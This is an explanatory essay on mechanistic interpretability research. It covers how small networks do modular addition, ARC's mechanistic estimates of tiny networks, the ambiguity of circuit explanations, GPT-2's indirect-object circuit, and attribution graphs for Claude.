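In modular addition, totals wrap around when they reach a fixed number, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to do addition that wraps around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

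The team found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30°, the sum 10 + 3 would go like this:

1. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. Ten is at 300°, so its cosine is 0.5 and its sine is −0.87. Three is at 90°, so its cosine is 0 and its sine is 1.
2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°.
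3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. One o'clock is at 30°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. Seven o'clock is directly opposite and gets −1.

This method gives some wrong answers scores close to that of the right one. Two o'clock scores 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles at once, each with a different step size. Adding a second circle to the 12-hour clock, with steps of 150° instead of 30°, shows why this helps.

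| Possible answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13, because the wrong answers that score high on one circle tend to score lower on the other.

Nanda and colleagues first suspected something like this because activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five circles. 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula involving only one circle.

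The team then replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas. The network's accuracy did not change, and its loss rose by only 3%. So the explanation passes the replacement test for most of the neurons, though the team had fitted the formulas to the same neurons' activity. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The rest of the activity was apparently slightly harmful noise, so the explanation describes a network that adds somewhat better than the real one.

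The analysis also explained grokking. Because the team knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network and see changes that accuracy alone could not have shown. The algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

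### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks trained on the same sums can learn different algorithms. They trained two kinds of small transformer to add on a clock with 59 hours. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the result. It used Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it was the same for every input. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it calculated the sum from them in a different way.

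The second network finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15°, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is directly opposite, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and every pair with that total has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Each of the other totals has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The area closest to each line is shaped like two opposite slices of a pizza.

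The Pizza algorithm works poorly when the two inputs are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the clock. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their totals. On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. A network's score for the correct answer should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are if it uses the Pizza algorithm, but not if it uses the Clock algorithm. The score did depend on this distance in the network with fixed attention. That network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when the researchers left it only one of its circles, but was 91.4% with three, because each circle gives a weak signal for different pairs.

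Zhong and colleagues also compared the outputs of the Pizza network, restricted to one circle, with the scores each algorithm predicts. The Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula explained about 75% even though the network was not using the Clock. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might well have found 75% encouraging and attributed the rest to noise.

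So Nanda and colleagues had a good explanation of the network they studied, but not of how small transformers do modular addition in general. Zhong and colleagues found that changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks used more complicated methods that did not involve circles.

A few months before Zhong and colleagues' work, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had called the original algorithm "completely understandable", but noted that its waves are specific to modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later looked for what the different adding networks have in common. It argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders.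 For example, if an hour on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it must be 1, 5 or 9. If it also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it can only be 1. Similarly, each of the network's circles narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave one. The match is only approximate on a clock like Nanda and colleagues', because 113 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

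In Marr's terms, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms for the same computation, and the newer account describes both at a more abstract level. The difference between them still matters, because predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing which algorithm it uses.

Similar explanations have since worked in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a diffusion model, a type of image-generating network, that had learned to answer the sums with pictures. Multiplication had seemed much harder to explain because researchers looked for a few simple waves and found all possible ones. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this happened because they had put the numbers in the wrong order.

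On a clock with seven hours, for instance, successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, so their product is the fifth power (2 + 3 = 5), which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock.) When the researchers arranged the numbers by their powers, the jumble turned into a few clean waves, and the network turned out to be multiplying by adding exponents. Its weights had not changed, so an algorithm that looks impossible to interpret may only need a different description.

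### Curve detectors written by hand

Researchers can also show that they understand a learned algorithm by writing it out without any training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* for part of InceptionV1, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves facing a particular direction. The team worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds these curve detectors from simpler neurons that detect lines and edges. They then built their own version with weights chosen by hand, which they called an "artificial artificial neural network".

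To detect an arch, for example, someone could give positive weights to neurons that detect a rising line on the left, a level line at the top and a falling line on the right, and negative weights to neurons that detect lines at other angles in the same places. A trained network contains only the weights, but a person who knows the rule can write similar weights for a curve facing any direction.

Cammarata and colleagues tested their handmade neurons by showing both networks computer-drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. The handmade neurons responded roughly as the learned ones did. The team had explained in an earlier article, *Curve Detectors*, that curves make a good test case partly because they are easy to generate.

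This is much better evidence than a match between a trained copy and the original would be. Unlike the trained decoder in Brunton and colleagues' digital sphinx, the handmade curve detectors contained nothing that could have learned to make up for a mistake in the explanation. But drawn curves are a limited test, since photographs also contain fur, shadows and partly hidden objects. The replacement test would be to put the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 in place of the learned ones and check whether it still recognised photographs as well as before. Even a perfect replacement would explain only one family of neurons.

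### Grading an explanation by what it can prove

The explanations of the adding networks and the curve detectors matched the networks only approximately, and whether the match was good enough was a matter of judgement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the match by how much an explanation helps someone prove that the network is accurate.

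One study trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller would. If the input is 7, 12, 40 and 41, for example, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40.

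In this method, a proof is a calculation based on the network's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. A good proof is short, which Gross and colleagues measure by the number of arithmetic operations, and tight, meaning the guaranteed minimum is close to the true accuracy. Either one alone is easy to achieve without understanding the network. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous number of operations, while guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes none. An explanation is useful to the extent that it shortens the proof without making the guarantee much weaker.

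| Method of proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that the network's calculation splits into three separate paths, so Gross and colleagues had to check only simple inputs. If the network was right on inputs such as 7, 7, 7, 41 and 40, 40, 40, 41, they could prove that it was also right on 7, 12, 40, 41. The third method goes further by using the rule about attention to deal with all sufficiently small numbers at once. It needs far fewer operations, but it has to allow for every way the network departs from the rule.

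The 70% figure is surprisingly low, since ordinary experiments suggested that the explanation was nearly complete. When the researchers removed the effect of the numbers' order on attention, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points. The two results are compatible because ablation tests whether the neglected parts matter in practice, while a proof must assume that they do as much damage as they could. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", meaning a worst-case one.

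The guarantee also tended to be tighter for networks that followed the attention rule more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. Its tightness is therefore a rough measure of how faithful an explanation is. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

But the method has a serious problem with noise. The attention rule comes from multiplying several tables of weights together, and each table departs slightly from the simple pattern. These small errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but Gross and colleagues had no short proof of this. When they assumed the worst about each table separately, the possible total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why the errors stay small.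 If so, an explanation could be entirely correct about the algorithm and still score badly. They suggested that estimating what typically happens, instead of guaranteeing the worst case, might help.

### Forty bits of surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, has taken up this suggestion. In January 2026 it released a collection of tiny networks that it had trained on simple tasks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, and challenged other researchers to explain them. ARC's *AlgZoo* argues that interpretability researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous networks and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

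ARC treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its structure. People usually estimate accuracy by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. Sampling can show that a network is 95% accurate, but not why. If a network has to choose between ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without running it. This is a mechanistic estimate, but a very poor one, because it ignores everything the network has learned.

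ARC wants to beat sampling because sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three conditions hold at once. If a network's structure shows that the conditions are independent and that each has a probability of one in a million, multiplying gives the disaster a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. Observing the disaster once by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

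One way to score a mechanistic estimate is to compare its error with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computing. The other is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to decide whether it has fully understood a network. It measures surprise in bits. Correctly calling a coin toss counts as one bit, and a 1-in-2,048 coincidence counts as 11, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. Listing all the weights normally fails this test, because it takes far more bits than training needed to make the network accurate.

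The easiest example is a network with ten parameters. It takes two numbers, one after the other, and is meant to output the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand. In that version, one neuron ends up with the second number minus the first, the other ends up with the first minus the second, and both replace negative results with zero. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the neurons end up at 2 and 0, and the network outputs the first position.

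The trained network does nearly the same thing. To choose a position, it in effect multiplies each input by a coefficient and checks which result is larger. The coefficients depend on which neurons are active, which divides the possible inputs into six regions, each with its own pair of coefficients. ARC worked out the accuracy by checking the following facts.

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten weights is positive or negative, and whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
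| Which coefficient is larger, in four of the regions | 4 |
| That the two coefficients are equal to within 1 part in 2,048, in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The last line adds the most surprise because those two regions contain the inputs that are almost equal, which the network can compare correctly only if it treats both in almost exactly the same way. The small difference between the coefficients implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. Measuring accuracy this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

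ARC concludes that 40 bits "plausibly" matches the amount of optimisation in training, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The claim of full understanding depends on this step, which is the weakest because ARC didn't measure the amount of optimisation. Still, the explanation looks complete by more ordinary standards, because it gives the right error rate, identifies which inputs cause the errors, and shows how to fix them.

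### From 32 parameters to 432

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation, so checking every region soon becomes impractical. The next network has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC saved work by using approximate symmetries in the network's weights, and the resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. It again built a better version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

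The next network ARC studied in depth has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and it finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what some of the neurons do. Neuron 2 approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number has raised the maximum. If the inputs begin 3, 7, 5, then after the 7 these neurons hold about 3 and 4, and after the 5 they hold about 7 and 0. Neither neuron goes below zero, so negative numbers don't count toward the maximum. Three other neurons build on these two. One stores how far the latest number falls short of the maximum, and the other two do the same for a maximum that leaves out one of the earlier inputs.

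ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. This isn't enough to show that ARC understands the trained network, though a working copy would normally be impressive evidence of understanding. The handmade network has 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's 16 have no known counterpart among them. ARC mostly could not isolate what eleven of the 16 do, because they are so densely connected. ARC had found a good way to solve the problem, but only part of the way the trained network solves it. It couldn't deduce from this why the trained network's accuracy is 95.3%, and it says that even matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

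Two readers of ARC's post made some progress in the comments. One found that four of the neurons follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained about 99% of the variation in those neurons' activity, though less in some cases. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour, and had not looked at most of the other neurons.

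The other reader, Martin Keane, reported that the network keeps track of position by moving its internal state along a spiral as the numbers come in. The state's angle indicates a position in the list, and a smaller correction distinguishes the largest number from the second largest. When he set every input except the largest two to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Almost every ablation damaged the network severely, which suggests that it has no spare neurons.

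Someone then asked Keane whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. He replied that he was getting close. He had begun working out which neurons are switched off at each step, because the rest of the calculation is then just multiplication and addition. In late August 2026, the abstract of Jacob Hilton's talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) still described ARC's tiny networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

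Many scientists would be satisfied with less than ARC demands. Physiologists accepted Hodgkin and Huxley's explanation of the nerve impulse although its predictions were only approximate, and they did not expect anyone to deduce it from the structure of the membrane. If Keane's account of the spiral holds up, it may let a person understand roughly how the network works and predict which inputs it will get wrong. ARC could reply that the 432-parameter network gets nearly one input in twenty wrong, and that an explanation without the interference between numbers omits the cause of these mistakes.

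### Estimates without an explanation for people

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the average activations, how much they vary, and further statistics of this kind, layer by layer up to the output. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes this as working "without running the model even once". For wide networks, the method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computing.

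A random network is in some ways easier to study than a trained one, because it has no learned algorithm to find. The paper conjectures that mechanistic estimates can also match any other method on trained networks, if the person making them knows how training selected the weights. It calls this conjecture bold, because it would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 update by an ARC researcher, acknowledges that this is far off. It says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of a network with learned structure.

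ARC also ran a contest for predicting the average activations of a network's neurons more accurately than sampling does. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), which lists the AI model Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, describes an entry that works through 32 layers without running the network. Part of the estimator was learned. This might improve its accuracy, but it would be odd to call the result an explanation, because a person who wanted to know why the estimator gave a certain answer would have to understand two networks.

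ARC would not regard this as a failure. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation may be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC cares whether an algorithm can use the explanation to make reliable estimates. ARC has therefore given up the intelligibility test, but its standard is still stricter than the ordinary prediction test, because a prediction counts only if it is deduced from the network's parts.

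### Many explanations of one network

Everyone discussed so far assumed that there was a correct explanation to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One of the networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and, like the two-switch network described earlier, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

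Simple logical steps can do this job in several ways. One is to check that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so they are different algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies that interpretability researchers use. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what its neurons do. They found 85 such circuits. Each had an average of about 536 interpretations in which every neuron performed a logical step consistent with its activity, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

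The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. Researchers test a proposed match by changing activations. Suppose they think a certain neuron represents "both switches are on". They run the network with one switch on, but give that neuron the activation it would have if both were on. If they are right, the output should change from 1 to 0. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 matches that passed every test of this kind, including at least one for each algorithm.

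The researchers knew every weight in this one network and still could not tell which account of it was right. The problem in the crab's stomach is different, because there many circuits produce the same rhythm and nobody knows which one an animal has.

Larger networks had even more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 using the first strategy and 8 using the second. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Training networks to do several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

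These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for two reasons. First, the tasks are so simple that a wrong explanation can easily fit every case. A network with two switches has only four basic cases to get right, while Nanda and colleagues' explanation had to fit 12,769 sums. Second, the test for circuits is lenient, since it checks only whether a part of the network can do the job alone, not whether the full network relies on that part. Many parts could pass this test even if it were clear which one the network uses.

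Méloux and colleagues make the related suggestion that a better standard would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a reason for anything it leaves out. They are less hopeful about choosing the smallest circuit, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more neuron.

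Another possible reply is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues point to an earlier dispute in which Makelov and others warned that some interventions work by activating a dormant pathway, which the network does not normally use. An explanation based on such an experiment would misdescribe the network. Wu and others responded in part that these explanations still let people predict and control what the network does. That is a reasonable defence if the purpose is control in familiar situations. It is weaker if the purpose is to predict what the network will do in a new situation, where two explanations whose predictions have matched so far may predict different things.

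Researchers can sometimes tell two explanations apart, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Both place numbers on circles and give the right totals, but they differ on whether numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle should cause trouble, and Zhong and colleagues could check whether they did. By contrast, Méloux and colleagues' explanations of the two-switch network had already passed all the checks that the usual methods require. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from a language model and that the problem may be less severe in larger networks, but argue that anyone who believes it is less severe should be able to show why.

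## Large language models: what has been claimed and on what evidence

Nobody claims to have explained a whole language model. ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters, and GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, has more than 100 million. Researchers instead choose one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, and try to explain how the model produces it.

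*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a review by nearly 30 researchers from companies and universities. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to "successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely. This combines the prediction and intervention tests, and also requires that success come from knowing the mechanism, so an oracle that merely predicted well would not count. Because of the "or", someone could meet this standard by controlling one behaviour without being able to predict any other. The definition also doesn't require an account that a person could keep in mind, although most of the work described below aims for one.

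The review divides reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. The best-known early study of a language model used parts that the designers had built in. Later studies mostly used features, which researchers have to extract with a second network.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The average gap in score was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

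GPT-2 keeps a set of activations for each word, and components called attention heads move information between words. Each head calculates how much weight to give every earlier word, then copies information mainly from the words with the most weight. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Wang and colleagues identified 26 that do most of the work in this task, and proposed that they find the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left:

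1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before and pass on its earlier position.
2. At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads use this signal to reduce the weight that the name movers give to "John".
3. The name movers copy the name with the most weight, now "Mary", to the output.

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran GPT-2 on a sentence but replaced the signal travelling along one route with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap between the scores for Mary and John shrank, the route mattered. They also checked that the name movers copy names in general. When they simulated a name mover giving all its weight to a name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

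Wang and colleagues then judged their circuit by three criteria. The first, faithfulness, requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that used unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the gap.

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and still leave out something important. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. If a researcher finds only one, that circuit will get a perfect score for faithfulness, but the model will still produce the answer when she removes it. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when researchers remove the same parts from both.

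GPT-2 has backup components of this kind. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A smaller circuit without them had matched GPT-2's normal performance more closely, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation. The full circuit still failed the hardest version of the completeness test. Removing heads at random, or one type at a time, affected the circuit and the model similarly, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 87% of the original gap.

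The last criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. Every head did, though for some the contribution was only about 1% of the gap. Wang and colleagues did not try to explain the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. GPT-2 cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

The team also used the explanation to predict a failure. If both names appear twice, crossing out the repeated names leaves no name to output. Adding a sentence about Mary in the middle raised GPT-2's error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while with a similar sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. The explanation only partly passes the prediction test, because the three-step procedure does not explain why GPT-2 was still right more than three-quarters of the time.

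### Later tests of the circuit

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues investigated why GPT-2 can still do the task when both names appear twice. In their version of the task, it predicted the right name about 89% of the time. They also ran the 26-head circuit on its own, which Wang and colleagues had not done for these sentences.

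| How often the sentence names the indirect object | Gap for GPT-2 | Gap for the circuit alone | Circuit as a share of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain when sentences repeated both names, even though the circuit's procedure should have failed on them. This happened because of how researchers isolate a circuit. In the original sentences, only John is repeated, so the circuit includes only the routes from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads. When researchers block every other route, those heads receive no information about the second "Mary". They can only mark John as repeated, which happens to give the right answer. In the intact model, a key inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names.

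Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits for the new sentences and found all the same heads, with some extra connections. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have identified the right heads but oversimplified how those heads work together.

The 87% is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how the circuit was tested. Researchers can replace the blocked activations with zeros, averages or activations from another sentence, and they can block whole heads or single connections. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different combination. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by disabling whole heads. The paper found that apparently minor choices often changed the score a great deal, so a percentage means little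 unless it is reported with the method that produced it.

GPT-2 may not have a single circuit for this task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean clusters, depending on which of the two names came first. In Pythia, another small language model, the wording of the sentence mattered more.

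Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for tiny networks but left open whether larger ones would be as ambiguous. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar ambiguity in GPT-2. They used an optimisation procedure to find a small set of connections that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both got every answer right. The team later found 20 good sets, and one with only three connections. None of those three was essential, since for each of them the procedure could find a good set without it.

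Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid account among many and should not count as "the" mechanism. One of their measurements complicates this conclusion. When they removed the first set of connections from GPT-2 and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names. Yet 93% of the second set remained, and that set works perfectly by itself. Either the few connections the two sets share are disproportionately important, or the rest of the network interferes with what remains of the second set. In both cases, as with Méloux and colleagues' circuits, a circuit's ability to do the task alone is weak evidence that it plays a role in the full model.

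### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are convenient to study because they are already there, but a single head or neuron often has several unrelated roles. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a 2023 attempt to avoid the labour of studying neurons by having GPT-4 describe what each neuron in a GPT-2 model responds to. The descriptions predicted the activity of more than 1,000 neurons well, but failed for the vast majority.

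A sparse autoencoder, the second network that researchers use to separate features, converts a model's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In its simplest form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the set of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and fᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once.

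Suppose two neurons represent three features. "Texas" raises the first neuron, "capital" raises the second, and "rabbit" raises both equally. If both neurons are at 3, the text could be about a rabbit, or about Texas and capitals together. The penalty is lower for one feature than for two, so the autoencoder selects "rabbit". This is a reasonable choice if texts rarely involve many features at once, but it is a mistake if the text was about the capital of Texas. Such coincidences are less likely with thousands of neurons, but the method always depends on the assumption that the true combination of features is a simple one.

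Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers usually read passages that strongly activate it and write down what the passages have in common.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the connections between features in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the previous October. One example is how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might look up Texas and then Austin, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

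The researchers first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder redescribes a model's activations, while a transcoder learns to compute what the model's neurons compute, using features in their place. The one for Claude had 30 million features. For a particular prompt, the researchers then added corrections for the transcoder's errors and kept the attention heads' weights from the original model. With these adjustments, the substitute gave exactly the same output as Claude.

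In this substitute, each feature's input is a simple sum, so the researchers could calculate how much every active feature contributed to every later one. If a Texas feature had a strength of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" had a weight of 0.5, it would contribute 1 to that feature's input. They showed these contributions as arrows between features in a diagram called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they removed the least influential parts of the graph, then grouped related features by hand.

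The simplified graph for this prompt shows the route Amodei described, from Dallas to Texas and then, with the help of features for saying the name of a capital, to "Austin". But there are also direct connections from Dallas to "Austin", so Claude seems to combine the two-step method with a memorised shortcut.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to check it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and Claude named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

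The most convincing check was to replace the features for one state with those for another. The researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find Claude's features for California, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude then output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced this output, so Claude must be able to use a representation of the state to find the capital. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, although some of these needed a stronger intervention.

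This clearly passes the intervention test for one step of one answer. It is weaker evidence that the graph shows everything important. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's stored information by editing a different place.

The checks were also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried the change at several layers, and used the layer where it had the largest effect. The way they made the changes guaranteed that some effects on other features would agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues relied mostly on the effects on Claude's final answers.

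The team sometimes found things they had not expected. In a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. The team had assumed that Claude wrote rhyming verse by improvising until it reached the end of a line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

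### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did not define "satisfying", so the estimate reflects how the researchers felt and gives little evidence of how accurate the graphs are. The estimate is closest to the intelligibility test. The published examples all come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

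The transcoder does much worse when it runs without corrections. In a version of the replacement test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model entirely with the transcoder's features, and the resulting model predicted the same next word as the original only about 50% of the time. They excluded words that were easy for the original model to predict, so the figure would be higher for ordinary text.

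The largest omission from the graphs is attention. They show what information the attention heads moved but not why the heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. It correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the option labelled B, but did not show how Claude identified 1945 as correct. In further experiments, the researchers found features that mark correct answers, but they could only guess at the rest.

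The corrections for the transcoder's errors are another problem, because they appear in the graph as inputs with no known source. When someone asked Claude to write malware in deliberately garbled spelling, almost all the activity the graph showed on the garbled words was error, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. The graphs also normally omit inactive features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature having been switched off. For example, Claude has features that make it decline to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them.

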